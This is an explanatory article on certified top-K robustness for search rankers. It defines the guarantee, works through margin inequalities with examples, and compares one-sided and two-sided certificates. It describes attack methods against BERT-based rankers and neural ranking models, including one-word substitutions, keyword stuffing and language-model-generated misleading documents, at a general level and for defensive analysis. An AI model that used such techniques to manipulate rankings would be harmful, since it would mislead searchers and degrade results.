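# Certified top-K robustness: provable guarantees for the results at the head of a ranked list

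## How are documents ranked, and how do attackers push one up the list?

Certified top-K robustness is a guarantee about a ranked list of documents, such as web search results. It guarantees that no document ranked below the first K places, where K is a number chosen beforehand (say 10), can get into them through any edit within a stated limit. "Certified" means that there is a mathematical proof of this for the list in question, not just good test results. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defined the property for search, borrowing the idea of a certificate from research on image and text classifiers. The threat comes from people who rewrite their web pages to climb the results, some of them in ways that make the results worse for everyone else.

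### From a query to a ranked list

A search system may have to search millions or billions of documents for each query. The most accurate models are far too slow to process them all, so nearly every large system works in stages. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo et al., 2025) describes the standard design, "retrieve-then-rerank". First, a fast and fairly rough method scans the whole collection and keeps several hundred or a thousand candidates. Then a slower, more precise model, called the ranker, puts the candidates in order. Most of the work on certificates is about the ranker.

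The two stages use different kinds of model because the models differ in how much they can compute before a query arrives. A classic first-stage method is BM25, a formula that counts how often the query's words occur in a document, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the document's length. A newer option is the bi-encoder, which turns every document into a list of numbers in advance. At search time, the system only has to encode the query and look for the closest matches. The second stage usually uses a cross-encoder, which processes the query and one document together as a single text. A cross-encoder can pick up negation and exact matches that a bi-encoder tends to lose, but it needs a separate run for every pair of query and document, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of documents (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*).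 Many cross-encoders build on BERT, a language model from Google. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) credits Nogueira and Cho with the first use of BERT for ranking text, in 2019.

The number of candidates varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a typical production pipeline in which the first stage cuts millions of documents to about 1,000, the second cuts those to about 50, and the third ranks the 50 carefully. Researchers often re-rank the top 100, as in *Beyond Relevance* (2026), and Wu and colleagues also used 100 candidates per query. A document that the first stage drops never reaches the ranker.

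The ranker usually gives each candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how well the document answers the query. It then sorts the candidates from highest score to lowest. A document's place is one plus the number of candidates with a higher score. Suppose four documents score 0.91, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.30. The third needs to gain just over 0.02 to take second place, while the fourth needs more than 0.44. If K is 2, the third document is therefore the main threat to the top two results.

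A pointwise ranker scores each document using only the query and that document. A listwise ranker processes several documents together, so the text of one can affect the rank of another. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) notes that some listwise models output an order without scores.

Commercial search engines also use scores, but the text of a page is only one input. Google combines many "signals" into a final score for each web page, according to the court's remedies opinion in the antitrust case against the company (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Some signals are simple counts, such as how often people clicked on a page for a particular query, and others come from deep-learning models. Notes released by the U.S. Department of Justice describe an internal Google tool that displays ten results in a table, with a score for each main signal and a total. An author who rewrites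 a page therefore controls only some of the inputs to its Google score. Most rankers in research on certificates are simpler and score only the text.

### Two measures of a good list

Researchers evaluate a ranker by having people judge which documents are relevant to a set of test queries, then checking how near the top the ranker puts the relevant ones. Two measures are especially common.

The first is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@K. Each query scores one divided by the rank of its first relevant document, or zero if there is no relevant document in the first K places. MRR@K is the average score over all queries. For example, if the first relevant documents for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 15, the queries score 1, 0.25 and 0, so MRR@10 is 1.25 / 3, or about 0.42.

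MRR looks at only one relevant document per query. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@K, takes account of all those in the top K, and of how relevant each one is. Every document has a grade $g$, for instance 0 for useless, 1 for partly relevant and 2 for highly relevant. The measure adds up the grades in the first K places, giving less weight to lower places, and divides by the total that the best possible order would earn:

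$$\text{DCG@}K=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}K=\frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{DCG@}K\text{ of the best order}}$$

Suppose K = 3, the top three documents have grades 2, 0 and 1 in that order, and no document below them is relevant. The sum is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. The best order would be 2, 1, 0, which gives 2 + 0.63 = 2.63. So nDCG@3 is 2.5 / 2.63, or 0.95.

If a worthless page now climbs from the tail into first place, the grades become 0, 2, 0, because the partly relevant document drops to fourth place and no longer counts. The sum falls to 1.26 and nDCG@3 to 0.48. A single promoted page has halved the measured quality of the list, although the ranker hasn't changed. The usual benchmark scores come from untampered documents, so they don't show this risk.

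### What an attacker can change

The attacker in this field is an author who wants a particular document to rank higher for a particular query. Authors can edit their own pages, so they do not need to break into anything. Trying to rank well is not wrong in itself. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "white-hat" search engine optimization, which improves pages within a search engine's rules, from "black-hat" optimization, which exploits loopholes.

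Picture a travel agent whose page contains the phrase "low-priced trips to Oslo by plane", and who wants to rank for the query "cheap flights Oslo". There are roughly four things the agent can do to the text:

- Replace words with synonyms, so that "low-priced" becomes "cheap". The page still has the same meaning and looks normal.
- Stuff the page with keywords, for example by repeating "cheap flights Oslo" thirty times at the bottom, perhaps in white letters on a white background.
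- Insert a word, a phrase or a sentence that the ranker happens to reward.
- Write a whole new page for the query, or a hundred of them.

Google's spam policies for web search cover tactics similar to all four. They forbid keyword stuffing, hidden text and mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, and they mention copying another site's content and swapping in synonyms.

Keyword stuffing is the oldest of these tricks and the easiest to catch, since the repetition is conspicuous. Liu and colleagues say this is why research has moved on to edits that a reader would hardly notice. In *One Word is Enough* (2026), Karmakar, Saha and colleagues move documents up in the results of BERT-based rankers by inserting or substituting a single word close in meaning to the query. In *Led to Mislead* (2026), the attacker adds more text to lift a document into the top K, while trying to preserve its original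 message and keep it natural to read.

An attacker can also write a new document, which has no original to stay close to. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a language model to write such documents. The attacker shows the model a few examples of documents that people have marked as harmful, and asks for a new one that reads fluently, stays on topic, contains false information and scores highly. A new document also has to be retrieved before the ranker can score it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat attacks on retrieval as a separate family from attacks on ranking, which start from a document that is already among the candidates.

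In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full access to the ranker's parameters and can calculate which word changes raise a document's score fastest. Attackers without this access can send the search engine many queries, record the lists that come back, and train an imitation of the ranker on them. They then run the white-box attack on the imitation. Liu and colleagues report that edits found this way often work on the real ranker too, and that ranked lists are good training material because they contain so much information.

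### Why there has to be a limit

An author who may change anything on their page can replace its text with that of the top-ranked document. A pointwise ranker that scores only the text must give both documents the same score, so the copy ties for first place. No such ranker can prevent this, so a robustness guarantee is possible only with limits on what the author may change.

A second reason for a limit is that a page ought to move up if the travel agent rewrites it to answer the query better. A guarantee against every possible rewrite would therefore be undesirable even if it were achievable. A defender wants to rule out promotion by edits that leave the page no more useful, and a limit is a crude way of identifying them. *RobustMask* (2025) lets the attacker alter at most R words of a document. Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace up to a set share of a document's words, each with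 a synonym from a fixed list for that word. Both limits are meant to preserve the meaning for a human reader.

This is not guaranteed, since synonym lists contain mistakes and a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The defender also chooses the limit, and real attackers can ignore it, for example by adding a sentence, which a proof about synonyms does not cover.

### Testing a defence and proving one

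Most defences are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them comes from trying out attacks. A common approach is to add edited documents to the ranker's training data and check whether the same sort of edit still works. Another is to train a separate detector to filter out suspicious documents. Liu and colleagues describe detectors based on BERT and its relative RoBERTa that spotted documents from known attacks with up to 99.5% accuracy, but did poorly on attacks missing from their training data. Attackers who learn of a defence can look for an edit that it wasn't trained or tested on, and the defenders then have to start again.

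A certified defence is meant to avoid this race. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certification as replacing the empirical test with a formal guarantee that, if an input has a certificate, the model's output stays the same for every change within the limit. For a ranked list, the "output" is whatever the certificate covers, such as which documents can occupy the top K. The guarantee holds for any edit within the limit, even if the attacker finds it with a method nobody has thought of yet.

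A list with a certificate is safe, but a list without one may be safe as well. Suppose the document at place K scores 0.60, and the highest score any allowed edit could give a document below it is 0.55. The list is safe, but computing that 0.55 exactly may be infeasible, and a method that relies on estimates may only show that the edited score stays below 0.65. Since 0.65 is more than 0.60, the method issues no certificate. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) calls such methods conservative, in contrast to exact ones, which settle every case but are computationally inefficient. The number of lists that a conservative method certifies is therefore a lower bound on the number that are safe.

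A certificate can be deterministic, meaning it always holds, or probabilistic, meaning it holds with a stated probability. Methods that produce deterministic certificates, such as solvers that work through a network's equations, mostly work only for small networks, according to *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024). For large models, the main alternative is a probabilistic certificate, usually obtained through randomized smoothing.

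Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a document, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and uses the average of the ranker's scores for the copies as the document's score. If an attacker changes a few words in the original, a good part of the altered copies could have come from either version, so the two averages can't be very far apart. One can calculate the largest possible gap without knowing how the ranker works internally, which makes the method usable with almost any model. However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed ranker, which uses these averages, and not to the original ranker. The averaging is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the time it takes as the method's main weakness. With 1,000 copies of each of 100 candidates, a single query would need 100,000 runs of the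 ranker instead of 100.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can score every possible altered copy, so the method estimates the average score from a sample. Wu and colleagues draw 1,000 altered copies, allow for an estimation error of 0.086 on scores that run from 0 to 1, and require at least 95% confidence before they certify a list. The remaining risk, up to 5%, is that an unlucky sample leads them to certify a list that fails the test. It is unrelated to how often attackers succeed. If 200 lists all failed the test, a procedure at this level might still certify about ten of them by mistake.

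## What exactly does a certified top-K guarantee promise?

Wu and colleagues define certified top-K robustness as a property of a single ranked list.

### The definition

Let $q$ be a query, $f(q,d)$ the score that the ranker gives document $d$, and $L_q$ the resulting ranked list. The tail, $L_q[K+1:]$, is everything from place K+1 down. Each word $w$ has a set of synonyms $S_w$, which includes $w$ itself. For a document $d$ made up of the words $w_1,\dots,w_M$, the permitted versions are

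$$S_d=\{d'=(w'_1,\dots,w'_M):\ w'_m\in S_{w_m}\text{ for all }m,\ \text{at most }\delta M\text{ words changed}\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of words the attacker may replace. With $\delta=0.1$, the attacker can change five words of a 58-word passage. Wu and colleagues mainly work with $\delta=1$, the hardest case, in which the attacker can replace every word that has a synonym.

The ranker is certified top-K robust on the list $L_q$ (Definition 3.2 in their paper) if

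$$\text{Rank}_{L_q}\big(f(q,d')\big)>K\quad\text{for every }d\in L_q[K+1:]\text{ and every }d'\in S_d$$

A certified top-K guarantee promises that if a document ranks below place K, no permitted edit to it can move it into the top K.

The guarantee covers a single query. Wu and colleagues keep the query fixed and leave attacks on it for future work. Someone who types "Oslo flights cheap" instead of "cheap flights Oslo" may get different scores, and the resulting list would need its own certificate.

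The guarantee also covers only one fixed list, made up of the candidates that the first stage delivered, in the order given by one version of the ranker. Retraining the ranker changes the scores, so the old certificates no longer apply. A page that joins the candidates later isn't covered either, because it wasn't in the tail of the certified list.

Every tail document has to stay out of the top K. With 100 candidates and K = 10, that means 90 documents, each with its own set of permitted edits. *RobustMask* reduces the problem to the runner-up at place K+1, which has the smallest gap to close. But some documents gain more from an edit than others. Karmakar and colleagues found that their one-word edits were most likely to raise a document, by any amount, if it ranked roughly 40 to 80. They suggest that documents near the top already score about as high as they can, while those near the bottom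 are too far off the topic for one word to help. Their strongest attack lifted documents by about 8 to 13 places on average, which would not take a document from place 60 into the top ten. Still, a document at place 60 that can raise its score by 0.50 may be a bigger threat than a runner-up that can raise its score by only 0.05.

The guarantee covers every permitted edit, so it fails if even one of them moves a tail document into the top K.

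The definition allows movement within the tail, so a document can climb from place 90 to place K+1 without violating the guarantee. When Wu and colleagues ran a synonym attack on lists that had certificates, 40% of the attacked documents in one collection and 57% in another still moved up, compared with 97% and 91% with no defence. Such a rise contradicts a certificate only if the document enters the top K. Other rises may still do harm, since moves in the middle of the list can affect which documents reach the next stage of a search system, as Karmakar and colleagues point out.

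### One inequality

For a pointwise ranker, the definition comes down to comparing two numbers. Editing one document changes that document's score and no others. Since a document's place is one plus the number of candidates with higher scores, an edited tail document stays out of the top K exactly when at least K documents still outscore it. That is the case exactly when its new score is below the score of $d_K$, the document at place K. So the guarantee holds if and only if

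$$\max_{d\in L_q[K+1:]}\ \max_{d'\in S_d} f(q,d')<f(q,d_K)$$

The left-hand side is the highest score any tail document can reach through a permitted edit. Wu and colleagues use the same condition for their smoothed ranker, which is also pointwise. The inequality must be strict because a document that ties with $d_K$ shares place K.

Take five documents with these scores:

| Document | Score | Highest score after a permitted edit |
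|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | not checked |
| B | 0.88 | not checked |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.54 |

K is 2, and permitted edits can add at most 0.15 to the score of C, D or E. The highest score any of them can reach is 0.85, which is below B's 0.88, so the list is certified. E can overtake D, but neither can reach the top two. If edits could add 0.20 to C's score, C could overtake B with 0.90 and the guarantee would fail.

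A quicker test uses the boundary margin, which is the score at place K minus the score at place K+1, here 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. No tail document starts above C, so if the margin is larger than the most that any tail document can gain, none of them can reach B. In the example, the largest possible gain is 0.15, which is less than 0.18, so the list passes.

However, the quick test can reject a safe list. Suppose C can gain 0.10 and D can gain 0.30. They can reach at most 0.80 and 0.70, both below 0.88, yet the largest gain (0.30) exceeds the margin (0.18). The list fails the test because the test combines C's starting score with D's gain. Wu and colleagues accept such false rejections in their certification method, which compares the boundary margin with an upper limit on the gain of any tail document.

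### What happens when several authors edit at once

Definition 3.2 covers one edited document at a time, with the rest of the list unchanged. In practice, different people might edit C, D and E at the same time. Wu and colleagues do not work out what their definition implies for such cases. The consequences below are deductions from the inequality and assume a pointwise ranker.

First, suppose that only tail documents change. Even if all the tail authors edit at once, the same K documents stay on top in the same order. Each edited document scores less than $d_K$ whatever the other authors do, because its score depends only on its own text. The top K documents keep their scores because their texts don't change. If C, D and E all make their best edits in the example, the scores become 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.54.

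Wu and colleagues leave for future work a guarantee that also fixes the order of the top K. A pointwise ranker already preserves that order under their attack, because the attacker doesn't edit the top K documents. The stronger guarantee would add something only if the attacker could edit those documents, or if one document's text could affect another's score.

The argument for smoothed rankers is about their exact average scores, which a real system only estimates. If the system draws new random copies for every search, A at 0.90 and B at 0.88 could swap places from one search to the next even if nobody edits anything. Reusing stored estimates would prevent this.

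Because the top K documents keep their order, measures that depend only on the first K places, such as MRR@K, don't change either. Liu and colleagues write such measures as a sum over documents, where any document ranked below K contributes zero. nDCG@K also stays the same if the edits don't change the relevance grades of the tail documents, which can affect the "best order" in the denominator. This assumption is usually reasonable, because synonym swaps are supposed to preserve meaning.

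A certificate rules out any change for its own query. This is much stronger than "top-K robustness" in Liu and colleagues' survey, which calls a ranker robust if its average score on a measure such as nDCG@K differs by at most a chosen threshold between the original and altered test data. If attacks lower nDCG@K from 0.9 to 0.5 for one query and raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 for another, the average is unchanged, although both lists are different.

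Certificates also limit how far the average can move, but the limit is loose unless most queries have one. The score of a query with a certificate can't change, and the score of any other query can change by at most 1. If 15% of the test queries have certificates, attacks on tail documents could still shift the average by up to 0.85.

Someone whose page is ranked second has an obvious reason to want first place, so people with pages already in the top K might also try to raise their rank. Wu and colleagues leave these pages out of the attack, on the grounds that there is no need to attack a user's top results.

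If edits to the top K documents only raise their scores, membership is still safe, because the tail documents stay below the old score of $d_K$ and the top K all score at least that much. Their order is no longer safe, since B needs a gain of just over 0.02 to overtake A. If A is the only relevant document among the candidates, the swap cuts MRR@2 from 1 to 0.5 and nDCG@2 from 1 to 0.63. Measures that ignore the order within the top K, such as the share of relevant documents found there, don't change.

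An author can also lower a page's score by accident, for example by rewriting it in plainer language. If B drops to 0.69 this way, or goes offline, C takes second place without any edit to C. Neither event violates Definition 3.2, which covers only edits to tail documents.

### When someone can push a page down

Deliberately lowering a competitor's page in the ranking is harder than raising one's own, because the attacker has to change text on somebody else's page. But an attacker can do this on a wiki, or on a product page where the ranker also uses customer reviews.

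Experiments show that small edits can move documents down a long way. Raval (2020), in *One word at a time*, lowered documents by several places by changing one to three words. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022), adding five words common in successful attacks, including "acceptable" and "rayon", pushed top-ranked documents down by 83 places on average. Such words will rarely be synonyms of anything they replace, so a synonym limit would probably block most such edits. The result shows that rankers can be very sensitive to harmful words, but it doesn't show that the same drop is possible within Wu and colleagues' limit.

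In the five-document example, suppose that permitted edits can also lower the score of A or B by up to 0.15, the same amount by which they can raise the others. Promoting C raises its score to 0.85, which is still below B's 0.88. Demoting B lowers its score to 0.73, which is still above C's 0.70. Doing both puts C ahead of B, 0.85 to 0.73. A list can therefore be safe against promotion alone and against demotion alone, but not against both together.

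A guarantee against the combination has to be two-sided: every top K document must stay above every tail document, even when the former make their worst permitted edits and the latter their best. Two recent papers prove tests for this, although neither is about attackers. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval*, compress the data that a search system stores about images of pages, which slightly changes every page's score. They prove that the set of top K pages survives if

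$$f(q,d_K)-f(q,d_{K+1})>\varepsilon_{\text{top}}+\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{top}}$ is the largest possible change in the score of a top K page and $\varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$ the largest possible change in the score of any other page. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a mathematical framework for retrieval, treat the case where both limits equal the same $\varepsilon$, so that the boundary margin has to exceed $2\varepsilon$.

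After the scores change, every top-K document still scores at least $f(q,d_K) - \varepsilon_{\text{top}}$, and every tail document scores at most $f(q,d_{K+1}) + \varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$. If the margin $f(q,d_K) - f(q,d_{K+1})$ is larger than $\varepsilon_{\text{top}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tail}}$, the first bound is higher than the second, so no tail document can enter the top K. The same argument applies whether compression or an attacker changes the scores.

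If edits cannot lower the scores of the top K documents, $\varepsilon_{\text{top}}$ is zero and the condition becomes the one-sided margin test. Otherwise, a two-sided guarantee needs a larger margin, up to twice as large. In the example, the margin would have to exceed 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, but it is only 0.18, so the list would lose its certificate. If edits could lower A and B by at most 0.02, the margin would only have to exceed 0.17, and the list would remain certified. A two-sided guarantee also protects only the membership of the top K, since A and B can still change places.

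Research on image classifiers routinely uses two-sided guarantees. A classifier scores each possible label, and *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines top-k robustness as the requirement that the k highest-scoring labels remain the same set under every small change to the image. One change can lower the scores of some labels while raising others, so there is no natural one-sided version.

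Adding the two limits is often too cautious for images, because a single altered image may not be able to lower one label's score and raise another's by the maximum amounts at the same time. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a basic test that assumes the winning label loses as much as possible while every other label gains as much as possible. The paper calls this test conservative and offers a tighter one, which directly limits the change in the gap between two labels. With a pointwise ranker, the two limits must still be added, because the two documents have separate texts. If one edit can lower B's score by 0.15 and another can raise C's by 0.15, an attacker who can edit both pages can close the 0.30 gap.

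### When the list was attacked before anyone certified it

So far we have assumed that no one manipulated the list before it was certified. Wu and colleagues measure their certification rates on such clean lists. A working search engine has to certify the list it has, and authors may already have spent years editing their pages to rank higher.

Suppose that B's original text scored only 0.65, so C, with 0.70, belonged in second place. B's author then swapped in some synonyms, all within the limit, and gained 0.23. The search engine now computes the same five scores as before: 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.39. It checks C, D and E, finds that none of them can gain more than 0.15, and issues a certificate. B could gain more because its text contained more useful words, but the test doesn't measure how far B's score can move.

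The certificate is correct, since no permitted edit to C, D or E will get that page into the top two. Unfortunately, the certificate now protects the promoted page, because C's author can't regain its place with any permitted edit.

Certified classifiers also have to work with whatever input arrives. For example, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built a program that checks whether a given output is robust, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. But a classifier's certificate also gives some protection against attacks made before the input arrived, because it guarantees that every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed image gets the same label. If an attacker made the observed image by changing a clean one by at most $\varepsilon$, both images get the same label, so the attack can't have changed the outcome.

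This reasoning doesn't apply to Definition 3.2. Getting from the observed list back to the clean one requires undoing the edit to B. Undoing it lowers the score of a top-K document, but a one-sided certificate covers only edits to tail documents.

A two-sided certificate would restore the protection. It guarantees that the top K set stays the same under every permitted edit to any of the documents, including edits that undo an earlier attack, so the clean list must have the same top K set as the observed one. In the example, B's original text is one of the permitted versions of B. It scores 0.65, less than C, so the list would get no two-sided certificate.

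The argument requires permitted edits to be reversible. Wu and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric, so if "cheap" can replace "low-priced", then "low-priced" can replace "cheap". Replacing words one for one also keeps the document's length the same, so undoing an edit changes as many words as making it did. If authors could add words but not remove them, the clean text might not be a permitted version of the edited text, and a two-sided certificate would then not cover the clean text.

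If the only worry is earlier promotion, the margin doesn't need to be doubled. Suppose that no permitted edit can move any candidate's score, including those in the top K, by more than $\varepsilon$. If B took C's place, B's original score was no higher than C's, so B now leads C by at most $\varepsilon$. The boundary between the top K and the tail lies between B and C, so the boundary margin is also at most $\varepsilon$. Requiring a margin above $\varepsilon$ would therefore exclude every list in which a permitted edit had already promoted a page into the top K, provided that nobody had also demoted the page it displaced.

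Wu and colleagues' test comes close to this by using the largest possible gain among the tail documents, which is 0.15 in the example. If it also allowed for how far edits could move the scores of A and B, the limit would be at least 0.23, and the margin of 0.18 would no longer be enough. Some lists that had not been manipulated would also lose their certificates.

None of this helps if the earlier edit went beyond the limit. If B's author added a whole paragraph rather than swapping synonyms, for example, even a two-sided certificate doesn't cover the original text. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows the same problem with images. Its "Shadow Attack" makes changes that are large in total but hard to see, and the classifier then gives the altered image both a wrong label and a strong certificate.

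Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked or whether the output is correct. In their example, a classifier returns the same label for every input, so all its outputs get certificates even though most are wrong. Similarly, a search ranker that ignores the text and sorts pages by publication date would get a certificate for every list, for any K and against any edit to the text, as long as no two pages share a date.

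## Why guarantee the top K and not the whole order?

A search engine could go beyond certified top-K robustness and guarantee that the first K documents also stay in the same order, or that no document in the list changes place. The second guarantee would include the top-K guarantee for every K, but very few lists could meet it, and much of the order it protects matters little.

### One margin, ten margins or ninety-nine

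Take a pointwise ranker, and let the author of any document make a permitted edit, including authors already in the top K. Assume that edits only raise scores. Let $m_k$ be the margin between places $k$ and $k+1$, $g$ the largest gain that any permitted edit can give any document, and $n$ the number of candidates. The following conditions are then sufficient:

| What stays the same | Sufficient condition | Margins to check if n = 100 and K = 10 |
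|---|---|---|
| The set of documents in the top K | $m_K>g$ | 1 |
| The set and its order | $m_k>g$ for every $k$ from 1 to $K$ | 10 |
| The full order | $m_k>g$ for every $k$ from 1 to $n-1$ | 99 |

The full order stays the same if no document can overtake the one directly above it, so guaranteeing it means checking every neighbouring pair. For an ordered top K, the margin between ranks K and K + 1 keeps lower-ranked documents out, and the K − 1 margins above it keep the top K in order. Edits to lower-ranked documents can't change the order of the top K documents relative to each other, so the first two rows differ only when documents in the top K are edited too.

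In the five-document example, the scores were 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.39, and edits could raise the score of C, D or E by up to 0.15. Suppose B's author can also raise B's score by up to 0.10.

| K | Margin below place K | Can a lower document get in? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Yes, B can overtake A |
| 2 | 0.18 | No |
| 3 | 0.30 | No |
| 4 | 0.01 | Yes, E can overtake D |

The list is safe at K = 2 and K = 3 but not at K = 1 or K = 4. The full order is not safe either, and it would still be unsafe if A were far ahead of B, because D and E are almost tied at the bottom.

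A certificate at one K guarantees nothing at another, because the margin at each K can be large or small regardless of the others. If an app shows three results from a list certified at K = 10, a page in fourth place could still climb into those three.

Longer lists make the full order harder to guarantee. If scores run from 0 to 1, the 99 margins between 100 documents add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/99, or about 0.01. Even with an exact test, each document's largest possible gain must be smaller than the margin above it, so the gains of the 99 documents below first place must average less than about 0.01. By contrast, the single margin at K = 10 can be almost 1. Wu and colleagues allow for an estimation error of 0.086 in their smoothed scores, so with their settings no list of 100 documents could get a full-order certificate, even if edits had no effect.

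### Measuring changes over the whole list

Research on the robustness of ranked lists began with the whole order. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, adapted a definition from image classification, where robustness is the smallest change that alters the predicted label. They represent each document as a vector $d$ of numerical features, such as counts of query words, and an edit as a vector $v$ added to it. The "pointwise robustness" of a ranker at a document is the length of the shortest edit that raises the document's score:

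$$\rho_{\text{point}}(d)=\min\|v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(d+v)>f(d)$$

(The word "pointwise" here describes the definition, which treats each document separately, and not the type of ranker.)

For a linear ranker, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, this robustness is practically zero. Increasing a feature with a positive weight by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, or decreasing one with a negative weight by the same amount, raises the score, so the robustness is at most $\varepsilon$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This holds for every linear ranker, and the result is useless because a higher score does not necessarily mean a higher place.

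Goren and colleagues therefore add a pairwise definition. For a document $d_1$ that scores at least as high as $d_2$, it asks for the shortest edit that lets $d_2$ overtake:

$$\rho_{\text{pair}}(d_1,d_2)=\min\|v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(d_2+v)>f(d_1)$$

With a linear ranker, $d_2$ can always overtake $d_1$ by copying its features and adding a little more, so pairwise robustness is never more than the distance between the two documents. The most efficient edit is in the direction of the weight vector $w$, and it only has to be longer than $(f(d_1)-f(d_2))/\|w\|$. Pairwise robustness is therefore the score margin divided by $\|w\|$, the ranker's sensitivity to edits. With a margin of 0.18, the edit must be longer than 0.18 if $w$ has length 1, and longer than 0.09 if it has length 2.

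This is close to the test for a top-K certificate, except that Goren and colleagues average over pairs of documents. The average can be high even when one pair is nearly tied. If one document in that pair is inside the top K and the other is outside, an attacker needs to swap only those two to change the top K.

They also argue that training with a stronger penalty on large weights makes rankings more robust, because a given edit then changes scores less. This explanation is incomplete, because the penalty helps only if the margins shrink less than the weights. Halving all the weights halves the effect of every edit, but it also halves every margin, so the order is as easy to change as before. RankSVM, the linear ranker in their experiments, has a training objective that pushes for a fixed score gap between more and less relevant documents, which tends to limit how much the margins shrink.

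The experiments use documents from a competition among 52 students in an information retrieval course. There were 31 queries and eight rounds, with five or six students competing for each query. They wrote plain texts of up to 150 words and earned bonus points towards their grade for ranking high. From the second round on, they could see the previous ranking and everybody's texts. Goren and colleagues ranked these texts with two rankers, RankSVM and LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees. They then compared each round's list with the next, using three measures:

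- Kendall's tau distance is the share of document pairs whose order has changed, from 0 for the same order to 1 for a complete reversal.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the first document in each list, then the first two, the first three and so on, and averages the shares they have in common. Each further depth counts for less, in this study by a factor of 0.7. Identical lists get 1.
- Top change is 1 if a different document takes first place, and 0 otherwise.

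| Average between rounds | LambdaMART | RankSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau distance | 0.343 | 0.264 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.613 | 0.703 |
| Top change | 0.599 | 0.401 |

RankSVM was more stable than LambdaMART on all three measures, but the top document still changed in 40% of the comparisons with RankSVM and 60% with LambdaMART. Shuffling five documents at random would change the top one 80% of the time. The students could rewrite their whole text, so these numbers don't measure what a bounded attack could do.

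This movement did little visible harm to the quality of the lists. Their average nDCG@5 was 0.84 with LambdaMART and 0.85 with RankSVM, because judges considered 1,113 of the 1,279 documents relevant. When nearly all the candidates are relevant, guaranteeing their exact order protects the documents' authors more than their readers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same student texts with eleven rankers in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), a year before they defined certified top-K robustness. BM25 had the fewest changes at the top and LambdaMART the most, with BERT in between. LambdaMART may have come last partly because the students had originally competed under a LambdaMART ranker and had tuned their texts to it.

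The three measures can disagree about which change is worse. Here are four changes to the list A, B, C, D, E, where the RBO values assume that the lists agree below fifth place:

| New order | Kendall's tau distance | RBO | Top change | Same top two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.1 | 0.700 | 1 | Yes |
| A, C, B, D, E | 0.1 | 0.895 | 0 | No |
| A, B, C, E, D | 0.1 | 0.974 | 0 | Yes |
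| A, B, E, D, C | 0.3 | 0.925 | 0 | Yes |

Kendall's tau distance is the same for a swap of neighbours anywhere in the list. It is highest for the last row, where nothing in the top two has moved. RBO gives more weight to the top, but it gives a worse score to swapping A and B than to replacing B with C. Top change doesn't measure anything below first place. Only the second row breaks a top-2 guarantee, and none of the three measures singles it out. They are useful for describing how much a list has moved, but a good average on any of them doesn't show that no item crossed a particular boundary.

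### Letting each item move a few places

Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2025), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, tried to certify positions throughout the list. The systems they studied search for images that resemble a query image. A neural network turns each image into a vector, and the system ranks the candidates by their vectors' distance from the query's. An attacker can make small changes to the pixels of the query or of the candidates. If the attacker changes the candidates, every one of them may move at the same time, either closer to the query or farther from it.

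The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, and limits how far its place can shift:

$$|\text{place after the attack}-\text{place before}|\le\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0$ for every candidate, the guarantee would cover the full order. Kakizaki and colleagues allow larger values because complete invariance "can be too strict".

To check the guarantee, they compute limits on how near to the query and how far from it each image can end up. An image's best possible place is one plus the number of images that are certain to be nearer. Its worst possible place is the total number of images minus those certain to be farther away. The same method works with scores. Suppose that an attack can move every score in the five-document example up or down by 0.08:

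| Document | Lowest score | Highest score | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1–2 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1–2 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.48 | 4–5 |
| E | 0.31 | 0.47 | 4–5 |

The list can be certified if documents are allowed to move one place, since every document passes with $\alpha=1$, but its full order is not safe because only C passes with $\alpha=0$.

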